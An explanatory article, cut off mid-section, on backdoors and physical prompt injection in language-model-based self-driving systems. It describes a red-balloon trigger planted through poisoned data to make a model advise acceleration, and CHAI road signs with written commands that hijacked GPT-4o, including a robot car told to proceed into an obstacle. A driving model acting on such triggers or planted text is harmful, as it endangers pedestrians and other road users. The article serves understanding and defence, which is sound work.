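# Backdoor Attacks on Self-Driving Systems That Use Language Models

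## What a backdoor is and how a self-driving car is built

A backdoor is a learned rule, usually planted on purpose, that makes a machine-learning model misbehave when a specific cue appears and behave normally otherwise. Some self-driving systems now use language models to interpret the road and choose manoeuvres, so a backdoor in one of those models could change how a car drives.

Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, built a model of this kind. It gave sound driving advice from road photographs, but advised sudden acceleration when a person holding a red balloon appeared in the picture. In the vehicles they had in mind, a conventional planning module turns such advice into control signals without anyone having to read it. They assumed that the attacker was the outside company supplying the model. A carmaker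 that bought the model and tested it on ordinary streets without balloons would have seen little wrong.

### The conventional driving stack

The driving stack is the chain of software that turns sensor data into steering, braking and acceleration. The conventional version has four stages, each using the output of the earlier ones.

Perception turns camera images, often combined with radar and lidar (laser ranging) data, into a list of surrounding objects with the type, position, size and speed of each, plus lane lines and the colour of the traffic lights. Prediction uses that list to estimate where every moving object will be over the next few seconds, often as several possible paths with a probability for each. Planning combines the outputs of perception and prediction with the route to decide what the car will do. Many planners first choose a meta-action, a high-level decision such as "slow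 down" or "change lane left", and then compute a trajectory, the car's planned positions (waypoints) over the next few seconds. Control uses the trajectory to set the steering angle, throttle and brake many times a second, correcting as the car drifts off the path.

Suppose a cyclist is 30 metres ahead. Perception reports a cyclist near the right edge of the lane, moving at 4 metres a second. Prediction gives an 80% chance that the cyclist carries on straight and a 20% chance of a swerve around a parked van. The planner produces waypoints that slow the car and keep it behind the cyclist. The controller follows these waypoints and receives no information about the cyclist.

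A downstream module is any part of the stack that takes another part's output as its input. In the simple chain above, such a module has little to check its input against, because it never gets the original picture. If perception leaves the cyclist off the list, the planner can choose a path through the cyclist, and a wrong entry in the right format looks just like a correct one. Production cars add independent checks around the chain, such as automatic emergency braking.

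### Who watches the road

The danger of a bad plan depends partly on whether a person is watching. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard also known as J3016, sorts driving automation into six levels according to the roles of the human user and the system. It breaks driving into subtasks, including steering, controlling speed, planning manoeuvres and monitoring the surroundings for anything that needs a response. The levels assign these subtasks as follows.

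| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over if the system cannot cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system (system does one of the two) | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional | System, in limited conditions | System | User, when the system asks |
| 4, high | System, in limited conditions | System | System |
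| 5, full | System, anywhere a person could drive | System | System |

The driver's role changes most between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the driver is the last check on the software's decisions, though a sudden manoeuvre may leave little time to react. The levels define roles, not behaviour, so SAE International still counts a person who stops watching the road under adaptive cruise control as the driver. At Level 3, the user may look away but must respond to a request to intervene, and the system must keep driving for at least several seconds after issuing one. This may not help much against a backdoor, because the system issues a request when it detects a failure or reaches the limits of its operating conditions, and a model that recommends acceleration with high confidence shows no sign of either.

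Most cars on sale are at Level 2 or below. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, tells buyers that every vehicle for sale in the United States needs the driver's full attention at all times, and that driverless vehicles operate only in limited tests and pilot programmes. Mercedes-Benz had been the exception since 2023, when its Drive Pilot system brought Level 3 to American roads. The system let drivers look away in traffic moving at up to about 40 mph on certain roads. According to Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving*, the newest S-Class reached the US without Drive Pilot, and the company now favours a more capable Level 2 system that also handles city streets. Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* reports that Mercedes is still working on a faster Level 3 version but has given no date.

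### Language models that read, see and steer

A large language model (LLM) is trained to predict text. In a car, it can reason in words about a traffic situation and pick an action. A vision-language model (VLM) also takes images as input and answers in text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and text and outputs motion, such as a trajectory.

*Reasoning-VLA* (2025) describes the field's move towards VLAs. Systems such as DriveVLM added a VLM to improve the car's understanding of the scene but, according to the paper, often neglected generating actions. Developers of VLAs instead take a large pretrained VLM and train it further to produce the actions itself. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists connecting symbolic reasoning to continuous vehicle control among the open problems.

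Inside a typical VLA, as Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, set out, an image encoder turns camera pictures into numbers, a language model combines them with the written task, and a decoder turns the result into commands. Most VLAs learn by imitation. Developers collect recordings of an expert and adjust the model to make the expert's actions more probable, which means minimising

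−Σ log π(aₜ | o≤ₜ, l),

where aₜ is the action the expert took at moment t, o≤ₜ is everything the sensors had recorded up to then, l is the written instruction, and π is the probability the model gives to that action. The sum runs over all the recorded moments. Nothing in the formula separates a good demonstration from a planted one. If every recording with a balloon in it shows hard acceleration, then accelerating at balloons is what lowers the sum.

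### Trigger, payload and the rates

A backdoor's trigger is the cue that activates it, and its payload is the behaviour that results. In Ni and colleagues' model, the trigger is the balloon and the payload is the advice to accelerate. When an attacker alters training data, the poisoning rate is the share of samples altered.

Two more rates describe how well the backdoor works. In a hypothetical example, an attacker alters 50 of 1,000 training samples, a poisoning rate of 5%. A tester then shows the trained model 200 images with the trigger and 1,000 without it.

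| Test images | Number shown | Model gives the payload | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the trigger | 200 | 170 | Attack success rate: 170 / 200 = 85% |
| Without the trigger | 1,000 | 4 | False activation rate: 4 / 1,000 = 0.4% |

The attack success rate means little without the false activation rate. A model that advised acceleration for every image would score 100% on both, and the fault would quickly become obvious when the car was driven.

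Even a false activation rate of 0.4% could make a backdoor noticeable. A car that queries its model twice a second makes 7,200 queries an hour, so if the road resembles the test images, the payload would appear without its trigger about 29 times an hour. Some planners would smooth over a single odd answer, but a test driver would probably notice something. Zero false activations in 1,000 images is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.3%, so a test of that size can't distinguish a backdoor that would stay hidden for months from one that would become noticeable on the first afternoon.

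Papers also differ in how they measure false activations. Ni and colleagues report a "false attack rate" measured on ordinary images without the trigger. Others test only near-miss scenes, which contain something similar to the trigger. That test is harder, so its percentages are not directly comparable with those from ordinary streets. The attack success rate can also be misleading, depending on the payload. If the payload is "brake", a clean model will also brake in some of the triggered scenes because braking is correct there, so the success rate includes some correct driving. Running a clean model on the same images and reporting both rates addresses this problem.

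What these percentages mean for a car also depends on whether the test was open-loop or closed-loop. In an open-loop test, researchers score a model's outputs on recorded data, so its answers don't affect the next picture. In a closed-loop test, the outputs move a simulated or real vehicle, so a mistake changes what the model sees next, and the test can show whether the vehicle recovers or crashes.

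### Attacks that leave the model alone

An attacker has to plant a backdoor before the model goes into use. Other attacks leave the model unchanged and act on what it sees. Classifying attacks by timing is standard in the security literature. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the stage of a system's life as one of the headings in its taxonomy of attacks. Li and colleagues divide threats to VLAs into those at training time and those at inference time, when the trained model is running. Vassilev, in slides for NIST, classes poisoning as a training-time attack and warns that open models create an opportunity for backdoors.

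CHAI, short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", differs from a backdoor attack, though it also ends with a driving model giving dangerous advice. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put signs carrying short written instructions where a vehicle's camera would see them, and the model treated the words as guidance. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) classifies this as physical visual prompt injection. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model reads. The attacker never touches the vehicle or its software and cannot see inside the model, but can send it test queries beforehand and knows the standing instructions its developer gave it. A search program uses this access to try out phrases and colours until it finds a combination that works across many pictures.

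UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) announced the work ahead of a 2026 security conference and reported an 81.8% success rate on driverless cars. That figure comes from recorded street photographs to which the researchers digitally added the signs, with no printed signs or full-size cars involved. They tested DriveLM, which gives a VLM six camera views and a series of questions about the scene, then prompts it for an action. The VLM was GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model that had no special training for driving and has since been overtaken by newer models.

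So this was an open-loop test, and the result varied a lot with the model. InternVL, a smaller model with downloadable weights, gave the attacker's answer 54.7% of the time. Burbano and colleagues then tried the same signs on photographs that the search had not used. GPT-4o still gave the attacker's answer 81.9% of the time, against 2.1% with no sign in the picture, which is strong evidence that the sign caused this. InternVL gave the attacker's answer 51.3% of the time with a sign and 33.1% without one, so the sign added only about 18 points, and both rates have wide error margins.

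The study used printed signs only in its test of a small robot car in a university building. A second robot car blocked its way, so the right command was to stop. GPT-4o told the car to go ahead in 4.3% of cases with no sign, 87.8% with a sign on the blocking car and 92.5% with a sign beside it. One of GPT-4o's explanations included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but its command was still to proceed. In the study's closed-loop simulation, a drone had to find a safe roof to land on. It chose the clear roof in every run without a sign, but landed on the cluttered roof in 92% of runs when the researchers put a sign there.

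A sign of this sort needs no access to the supply chain, and the same sign could work on every vehicle that runs the same model. Passers-by can read it, although the researchers also got unsafe answers with signs in Chinese and Spanish, which many English speakers would understand little of. A backdoor needs access to the training data or the model itself, perhaps months ahead, but its trigger can be an everyday object that nobody would think to remove. Inspecting a model for hidden rules does nothing against CHAI, which doesn't plant any, and a filter that looks for suspicious text in the camera image will miss a backdoor trigger such as a balloon.

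### Whether it has happened on a road

Ni and colleagues, Burbano and colleagues, and Ismail (*Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, 2026) mention no case of a backdoored language model in a road vehicle. None of them set out to search crash or recall records, so this is weak evidence that no such case has occurred.

A better reason to expect few cases so far comes from a source inside a self-driving firm, who told Ismail in February 2026 that no production car had yet been governed solely by a vision-language model. That statement does not rule out cars in which a language model has a share of the decision. Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, said that sign attacks would matter only to a system that relied on a VLA alone for sensing and control. Mobileye has an interest in that answer because it sells a design that combines several models with separate safety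 limits.

A real case might also be hard to recognise, because a crash caused by a backdoor would look like any other bad decision by the software. To find the backdoor, an investigator would have to suspect the object in the scene and then run the model with and without it.

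## Where language models are used in self-driving systems

Conventional perception software detects the kinds of object its developers trained it on and can miss others, such as debris or an unusual animal on the road. Developers put language models in cars mainly to address this, because a model trained on text and pictures from the internet has learned about far more things than any set of driving recordings contains. *DriveVLM* (Tian, Gu and colleagues, 2024) shows a model interpreting a traffic officer's gesture as a signal to proceed. *LLM4AD* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2024), a review that compares about thirty systems, adds two more reasons, which are that passengers can give instructions in ordinary speech and that the model can explain its decisions in words.

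The review found no standard form for the input or output, so the language model's role varies a lot between designs. Most designs put the model in one of four places.

| Placement | What goes in | What comes out | How often | What uses the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM that picks a manoeuvre | Text description of the scene, often with similar past cases | A meta-action | About once a second, in simulation | Code that carries out the manoeuvre |
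| Slow VLM beside a fast planner | Camera images, route, speed, detected objects | A rough trajectory or a meta-action | Two or three times a second | The planner, which refines it |
| VLA that outputs the trajectory | Camera images, route command, the car's recent motion | A trajectory, often with a reasoning trace | Up to ten times a second | The controller |
| Model outside the driving loop | Recorded drives, or a passenger's words | Labels, examples for a smaller model, simulated scenes, answers | Offline or on request | Training and testing software, or a person |

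### Picking a manoeuvre from a text description

*DiLu* (Wen, Fu and colleagues, 2023) is an early system that describes traffic to the LLM in text, without images. A program takes the position, speed and acceleration of each nearby vehicle directly from a motorway simulator and writes them out in standard sentences. The system then searches a store of past scenes, called a retrieval memory, for those with the most similar descriptions. Each stored scene includes the written reasoning that led to a good decision.

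The scene description, the retrieved cases and some standing instructions go to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with a number for one of five meta-actions: accelerate, hold speed, slow down, change lane left or change lane right. A decoder reads the number and passes the manoeuvre to the simulator.

Most of the difference in performance came from the memory. A complete run lasted 30 decisions, one per simulated second, without a collision. With no memory, the median run ended in fewer than five decisions. With 40 stored cases and five of them in each prompt, the model completed almost every run. People wrote the first five cases and the system added the others. After each run, a second LLM reviewed the decisions, corrected those that had led to a crash and stored the results for later use. A stored case can therefore change how the car drives without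 any change to the model.

Wen and colleagues also compared DiLu with GRAD, a planner that learns by trial and error. DiLu succeeded in 70% of runs, and GRAD succeeded in 69% after 600,000 practice episodes. In denser traffic on a wider road, which neither system had practised on, DiLu's success rate fell to 35% and GRAD lost 85% of its performance. These figures are rough because each setting had only ten test scenarios. A 35% success rate is very low for a system that knew the exact position of every other vehicle.

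DiLu took 5 to 10 seconds to reach each decision, partly because its requests went to a remote service. A simulator can pause for that long, but a car at 100 km/h would travel 140 to 280 metres in that time. Other systems in Cui and colleagues' review also use only text but produce different outputs. LaMPilot's LLM, for instance, writes short programs that guide the car.

### A slow model beside a fast planner

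Tian and colleagues, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, dealt with the delay by running a VLM alongside a conventional planner, a combination they call DriveVLM-Dual.

The VLM takes camera images from the present and the previous three seconds. It describes the weather, road and lanes, identifies the few objects most likely to matter, and predicts how each could affect the car. If a conventional 3D detector has found the same object, the software adds the object's position, heading and past path to the prompt, because VLMs are poor at judging distances. The model then outputs a sequence of meta-actions chosen from a list of 17, a short description of the decision (what to do, in response to which object, for how long), and a trajectory.

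This slow trajectory goes to the planner. In the paper's notation,

W_fast = Planner([W_slow, f]),

where W_slow is the VLM's trajectory, f stands for the planner's other inputs and W_fast is the refined trajectory. A neural planner takes W_slow as an extra input, as in the formula, while a planner that searches for the best path uses it as the starting point of the search.

Tian and colleagues ran the system on a production car with two Orin X processors, one for the VLM and one for the fast driving software. The VLM took 410 milliseconds per answer on average, during which a car at 50 km/h moves nearly 6 metres. The two run asynchronously, so the planner may be using a slightly old suggestion from the VLM.

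The effect of a backdoor in the VLM depends heavily on how closely the planner follows the VLM. The paper's open-loop results on nuScenes, a public set of recorded city drives, give some indication of this. The neural planner UniAD, working alone, strayed 1.03 metres on average from the path the human driver took. With the VLM's trajectory as an input, its error fell to 0.39 metres, almost the same as the VLM's own 0.40. A stronger planner, VAD, improved only from 0.37 to 0.31 metres. The most likely explanation is that a weak planner mostly copies the VLM's trajectory. The trajectories in these tests were ordinary, though, so the results can't show what either planner would do with a dangerous one.

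In some designs, the language model does not produce a full path. *Less is More* (2025) describes Senna, in which the vision-language model outputs only a decision and another model computes the waypoints, because large models are imprecise with numbers.

### A model that outputs the path itself

*EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with no separate planner, developed at the robotaxi company Waymo and built on Google's general-purpose Gemini. The model takes video from cameras all around the car, a route command such as "turn left", and the car's recent positions written as text. It outputs a list of future positions, also as text, which other software converts into acceleration and steering.

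EMMA can learn to plan from any recorded drive, because the only labels it needs are the positions the car went on to occupy. Avoiding human labelling makes training data cheap, but it also means that nobody has to look at a recording before the model learns from it.

EMMA can also write a rationale covering the scene, the important objects and their coordinates, what those objects are doing, and one of 12 high-level decisions. Hwang and colleagues found no significant difference in quality whether EMMA wrote the rationale before or after the path. They suggest that a car could produce the path first and skip the rationale when time is short.

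NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a VLA that writes a short reasoning trace, after which a smaller network, the action expert, outputs the path as 64 waypoints, one for every tenth of a second. The action expert calculates the positions from accelerations and curvatures, which keeps the path within what a car can physically do. In the closed-loop tests, a controller steers the simulated car along the path. The paper breaks down the time per decision as follows, in milliseconds.

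| Step | Path only | Reasoning, then path (Alpamayo-R1) | Reasoning, then path written token by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode the images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Process the whole input | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Write the reasoning trace | none | 70 | 70 |
| Produce the path | 9 | 9 | 222 |
| Total | 29 | 99 | 312 |

The trace was 40 tokens long, where a token is a small unit of output such as a piece of a word, and it took about two thirds of the total time. The measurements were made on an RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation graphics card far more powerful than the chips in most cars.

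Alpamayo-R1's 70 milliseconds of reasoning moderately improved its driving. In open-loop tests on difficult scenes, the closest of the model's six predictions was 0.87 metres off on average, against 0.99 for a version without reasoning. On ordinary scenes the gap was smaller, 0.79 against 0.83. In 75 closed-loop simulations, the car left the drivable area in 11% of scenarios with reasoning and 17% without. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, a change well within the margin of error. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), a reference page about the models, reports a 35% cut in close encounters for Alpamayo-R1, but in the paper 35% is the reduction in leaving the drivable area.

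The reasoning trace is also an imperfect guide to the path the model plans. When the Alpamayo-R1 team rewarded the model only for good reasoning, an automated grader's score rose from 3.1 to 4.5, but the measured agreement between the reasoning and the path fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding a reward for agreement raised agreement to 0.85. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) gave two released Alpamayo models slightly garbled text commands, like those a speech recogniser might produce. Changes in the reasoning and changes in the path were only weakly correlated. Sometimes the path shifted a lot while the explanation barely changed, so a sensible explanation does not guarantee a sensible path.

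### What limits these models in a car

Speed is the most obvious limit, though response times have fallen from several seconds in DiLu to a tenth of a second in Alpamayo-R1. Much of the gain came from limiting the model's output. When Tian and colleagues cut their model's vocabulary to its 1,024 most frequent words, the time to write an answer fell from 130 to 71 milliseconds.

Cui and colleagues warn that language models can hallucinate, producing outputs that are false or make no sense, and according to the DiLu paper, its method does not eliminate the problem. Language models can also lack spatial precision. On nuScenes, the paths DriveVLM produced without a planner led to a collision in 0.27% of cases, twice the rate of the planner VAD alone. Combining the two lowered the rate to 0.10%. EMMA relies on cameras because it cannot combine them with lidar or radar, a limitation that Hwang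 and colleagues list among the obstacles to using it on real roads.

Larger models can be more accurate, but they take more computation to run. In NVIDIA's tests, a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) made 11% smaller path errors than one with 0.5 billion. Tian and colleagues got their benchmark results with 9.6 billion parameters but kept to models under 4 billion for the car. Cameras add to the load, because six to ten of them can produce thousands of tokens at every time step. In the Alpamayo-R1 experiments, the model used two of the seven cameras on each recording vehicle, both forward-facing.

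NVIDIA's current flagship model, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters. NVIDIA measured its peak memory use at more than 70 gigabytes with seven cameras. The company's in-car computer, DRIVE AGX Thor, has 64 gigabytes, so a model this large has to run outside the car.

### Outside the driving loop

Developers usually get a large model's ability into a car through distillation, which means training a small model to copy a large one. NVIDIA calls the Alpamayo models "cloud-side teacher models" and expects developers to run smaller student models on the vehicle. The student may contain no language model. According to *Less is More*, a system called VERDI uses a VLM's reasoning to train a lightweight driving model and needs no VLM on the road. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* lists a group of such designs, including VLM-AD and DiMA. A carmaker that inspected one of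 these cars would find no language model, even though one had shaped how the car drives.

Large models also label training data. Hwang and colleagues used Gemini to write scene descriptions for EMMA's training rationales, with no human labelling. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 2 Super on roughly 3.7 million reasoning traces, and its public training set includes 1,728 human-verified labels. NVIDIA now offers the model to other companies for labelling their recordings and says it shortens the work "from months to days". That is a sales claim, but at this scale people are unlikely to check every label.

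Simulation is a related use, although the models are not mainly language models. In February, Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model, which generates camera and lidar images of traffic situations. One simulation starts from a real encounter with a vehicle going the wrong way and generates a continuation. Waymo uses simulations to train and test its driving software, so an error in the simulator can affect the car even though the simulator doesn't run in it.

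Some systems let conversation with passengers change how the car drives. In the framework Cui and colleagues describe, a passenger may mention that friends are waiting. The LLM then writes a short program that raises the target speed, and an executor runs the program on the vehicle. Talk2Drive, which the review calls the first system to put an LLM on a real autonomous vehicle, turns commands into code in this way. An LLM that can change the target speed is part of the driving stack, unlike one that only answers questions.

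### What is on the road in late 2026

Waymo offers the clearest documented case of a VLM in a driverless car. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a two-part model. The fast part combines camera, lidar and radar data to find objects, and a slower "Driving VLM", which Waymo trained using Gemini, handles rare and complicated situations from camera data. Waymo (2026) gave the same account in an August blog post. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* confirms that Waymo's current vehicles use this hybrid rather than an EMMA-like model alone. To explain the fast part, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov gave the example of an object appearing from behind a parked car, where "milliseconds really matter". *Waymo AI*, bengravell's personal summary of the 2025 post, adds that the cars run small models distilled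 from larger ones.

People can't directly read all of the VLM's output. A diagram in Waymo's 2026 conference slides labels its outputs as text, rationales and embeddings. Embeddings are lists of numbers that encode what a model has extracted from its input. The diagram also shows a decoder that produces driving actions. If the decoder uses the embeddings, as the labels suggest, a person who read only the text would miss part of the VLM's influence. The slides report more than 170 million driverless miles up to December 2025 but don't specify how many involved the VLM.

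Waymo executive Thirumalai told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that the company had tried pure end-to-end systems, in which one network turns raw sensor data into steering commands. Thirumalai said they did not meet Waymo's safety standard at the scale on which it operates. Waymo has the data to judge this, but it also has a commercial reason to criticize its rivals.

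NVIDIA publishes more documentation than any other supplier, and it shows that Alpamayo had not reached customers' cars by summer 2026. In August, NVIDIA expected the first production vehicles with distilled Alpamayo models around the end of the year or early 2027. The Alpamayo-R1 team drove a test vehicle through city streets without human intervention, but the paper does not report the distance. When it launched the family in January, NVIDIA (2026) named the carmakers JLR and Lucid and the ride-hailing company Uber. NVIDIA now explains on its reference page that these organisations showed interest, which is different from confirmed deployment, and that the same is true of the more than 600,000 downloads of the models.

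NVIDIA's other driving products are easy to confuse with Alpamayo. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Aligns Open Reasoning Models and DRIVE Hyperion* reports that the new Mercedes-Benz CLA runs NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software. NVIDIA lists Mercedes-Benz, Toyota, General Motors and others as partners for its DRIVE computers and sensor platform, but warns readers not to count them as Alpamayo users.

Tesla and the British company Wayve advertise more about their driving systems than they document. Axios lists both among the companies building end-to-end networks that they describe as capable of humanlike reasoning, and Understanding AI finds their descriptions similar to Waymo's. Neither account establishes that a language model runs in customers' Teslas, since an end-to-end network can turn camera images into steering commands without using language. Wayve has worked on language for years, but Wen and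 colleagues report that its 2023 model, LINGO-1, commented on driving and did not control the car.

The best technical evidence for Li Auto is still the DriveVLM-Dual paper, which describes a 2024 test of the system on a production vehicle. The test shows that a carmaker could fit a VLM into a car it already sold, but not how many customers had a VLM in their cars. In March 2025 Li Auto announced MindVLA, a single model that combines seeing, reasoning in language and acting.

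XPeng, another Chinese carmaker, has moved away from language. It said in November 2025 that its second-generation VLA goes directly from camera signals to actions, without first translating the scene into words. The product announcement gives little detail about how the model works internally. Skipping the words saves time, as the Alpamayo-R1 measurements show, but leaves no reasoning trace to check. The risk of a backdoor remains because the model still learns from driving recordings.

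## How a model's output becomes steering and braking, and who sees it

A language model's output always passes through another program before it reaches the brakes. That program reads the output in a fixed form, and the form largely determines which mistakes the program can catch. Most designs use one of four forms or a mixture of them.

### Meta-actions that set the planner's goals

The model can output a meta-action and leave the path to the planner. *OccVLA* (2025) describes three speed actions (maintain, accelerate, decelerate) and six directional ones, which include turns, lane changes and stopping. A lightweight planning network turns the chosen pair into coordinates. Some formats add timing. *Counterfactual VLA* (2025) divides the next 6.4 seconds into intervals, so the model can output "Keep Speed" for the first 0.9 seconds and "Accelerate" for the rest.

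A conventional planner needs these words as numbers. Such a planner typically gives each candidate path a cost and picks the cheapest. A simplified cost might be

J = w₁ · (risk from nearby objects) + w₂ · (v − v_target)² + w₃ · (harshness of the ride),

where v is the speed along the path and the weights w set how much each term matters. A parser could turn "decelerate" into a lower v_target, "yield" into a point that the car may not pass, and "drive cautiously" into a larger w₁.

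The parser can reject a word that isn't in the vocabulary, or time intervals that overlap. The planner makes sure the car can physically follow the path, and can avoid detected objects if it has its own list of them. Neither program checks whether the manoeuvre makes sense, so both accept an unnecessary "decelerate". *DriveMA* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds rules that compare the meta-action with the trajectory the model generates. Such rules can catch a "decelerate" followed by a path that speeds up, but not an unnecessary "decelerate" followed by a path that slows down.

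### Waypoints that a planner refines

In DriveVLM-Dual, by Tian and colleagues, a planner searches for the best path by improving the VLM's rough trajectory step by step, so it tends to end at a good path close to that trajectory. If the rough trajectory passes a parked van on the left, the refined one will probably pass on the left too, even if waiting behind the van would have been better. The planner can limit acceleration and curvature and keep its distance from detected objects, but the VLM's trajectory may already have determined whether the car passes left, passes right or waits.

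Peng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Brain, Fast Planner*, give the VLM less freedom. Their vehicle is a wheeled robot that drives on pavements, not a car, but the method would carry over. The planner produces a fresh set of candidate paths 5 to 20 times a second and scores each one. The software draws the candidates on the camera image, and the VLM answers with the number of the one it prefers, usually a second or two later. By then the robot has moved, so the software uses the old choice only to adjust the scores of the new candidates:

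S_fused(τᵢ) = S₁(τᵢ) + λ · e^(−Δt/T) · Sim(τᵢ, τ_vlm).

Here S₁ is the planner's own score for candidate τᵢ, Sim measures how closely the candidate resembles the path the VLM chose, λ sets the VLM's influence, and Δt is the age of the VLM's answer. T is a constant of 3 to 5 seconds. With T at 4 seconds, an answer half a second old keeps 88% of its weight and one 5 seconds old keeps 29%.

If the VLM's answer is unreadable or arrives too late, the robot follows the path the planner ranks highest. Peng and colleagues call any choice by the VLM "safe by construction", because the planner has already removed paths that would hit something. This holds only if the planner has accurate information about the obstacles. In simulation, the robot still succeeded more than 80% of the time when answers came 5 seconds late, whereas the success rate of a version that kept following the VLM's old path fell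 sharply once the delay passed 2 seconds.

The decay limits the influence of stale VLM answers but does little to stop bad ones. The robot queries the VLM every second, so a VLM that favors the same bad candidate in every answer keeps renewing its influence.

### A decoder that outputs the whole path

A VLA produces a path without a separate planner. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* lists several ways to turn the model's internal state into a path, including writing the path out as numbers in text, computing it directly with a small network, and generating it with a diffusion model, which refines noise into a path.

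Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) describe two of these designs in detail in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. AutoVLA has a codebook of action tokens that stand for physical movements. It writes its reasoning first and then generates a sequence of these tokens, each depending on everything written before it. The Alpamayo models' action expert is a diffusion network that runs after the model has written its reasoning trace. That network has access to both the image features and the stored results of writing the trace (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *VLADriveBench*), so it can draw on the words, the images or both.

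The path then goes to a controller. In Nguyen and colleagues' simulations, the controller for Alpamayo calculates a target speed from several future waypoints, so one odd waypoint makes little difference. A codebook limits the model to movements a car can make, and a controller can cap the braking force. None of these steps compares the path with the road, so the carmaker would have to add a separate safety layer to do that.

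### Hidden features with no text

Some designs pass only the model's internal numbers to the planner. ORION, a research model, writes answers to questions about the scene, but its planner receives only a single embedding called a planning token, not the text. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) describes a slow model that adds one new camera frame to its stored internal state every few control cycles. A small, fast network reads the latest state in every cycle and produces the path. With 5 updates a second, a car at 50 km/h moves 2.8 metres between updates.

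Running the two parts separately is attractive because it is faster. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) puts the speedup at about 1.3 to 1.5 times on NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots, although its authors knew of no widely adopted open-source version of the design that uses a diffusion model.

The receiving network can check that the array has the right size, holds valid numbers and isn't too old. It has no vocabulary to compare the array with, and the values have no physical units, so it can't tell whether one is too large. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) leaves open how to verify that a model keeps the benefits of its written reasoning once that reasoning has moved into hidden states.

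### A "yield" message at 50 km/h

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres a second) when a pedestrian steps towards a crossing 45 metres ahead. The car's VLM answers twice a second and its planner runs ten times a second, so the car covers about 7 metres between VLM answers and 1.4 metres between planner cycles.

| Time | Distance covered | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 0 m | The camera records the pedestrian, and the VLM starts on the image |
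| 0.5 s | 6.9 m | The VLM outputs "yield" and names the pedestrian. The parser finds "yield" in its vocabulary and sets a stopping point 3 metres before the crossing |
| 0.6 s | 8.3 m | The planner picks up the new goal in its next cycle and outputs waypoints that get closer and closer together. The controller compares them with the car's speed and requests braking |
| 1.0 s | 13.7 m | The VLM's next answer arrives. The car has already slowed to 46 km/h |

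At 0.6 seconds the car has 33.7 metres left before the stopping point. The braking it needs is v²/2d, or 13.9² / (2 × 33.7), which comes to about 2.9 m/s². That is firm but ordinary. (The example ignores the short delay in the brakes themselves.)

The delay is longer if the pedestrian appears just after the VLM has taken in an image, because the VLM finishes that answer before it starts on an image that shows the pedestrian. The "yield" then arrives up to a second after the pedestrian appears, and the planner picks it up by 1.1 seconds. By that point the car has covered 15.3 metres and needs to brake at 3.6 m/s².

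A false "yield" produces the same numerical brake request as a correct one. The planner's own object detection offers some protection if the VLM wrongly outputs "proceed", because the planner can still brake for a pedestrian it has detected. It offers much less against a false "yield" on an empty road. Stopping there may endanger a driver behind, but it passes any check for collisions ahead.

### What people can see

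Occupants can usually see the lane, the nearby vehicles and sometimes the planned path drawn on a screen. In the example, the software can't draw the shortened path until the planner has computed it, which is also when the car starts to brake. Occupants can therefore see what the car is doing, but rarely in time to stop it.

A carmaker could also display the reasoning traces, but they would appear too fast for anyone to read in full. Alpamayo-R1 can produce a 40-token trace about ten times a second. Forty tokens is roughly 30 words, so someone reading four words a second would need more than seven seconds to read one trace, and the model could produce another 70 in that time. A usable display would need other software to select or summarize the traces.

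Robotaxi companies also employ remote staff who can view a car's camera images and advise it, typically after the car has requested help. As with takeover requests at Level 3, the car would not request help if its system made a wrong decision with high confidence. Staff would probably be too late anyway. When Peng and colleagues' robot sent queries to a VLM over a mobile network, the delay was 1.5 to 3 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels 21 to 42 metres in that time.

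Engineers can see the most, but only afterwards and only if the car has kept the right data. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) used the camera frames, the video up to the moment of the decision and the car's position to judge whether Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning traces were sound. A log of the text alone would not have been enough. Repeating a decision exactly also requires the random seed, because these models choose their outputs partly at random. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) reset the seed before every run so that any difference came from the image. If the model passes hidden features to the planner, the log contains arrays of numbers that an engineer can interpret only by experimenting with the model. Waymo's published diagram shows embeddings alongside text and rationales, which suggests that this problem is not confined to research models.

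### Whether the reasoning trace causes the action

An engineer who finds "slow down for the pedestrian" in a log will naturally take it as the reason the car slowed down. Whether it was depends on how the model works. Manalu and colleagues write the two steps as

c ~ p(c | x), then a ~ p(a | c, x),

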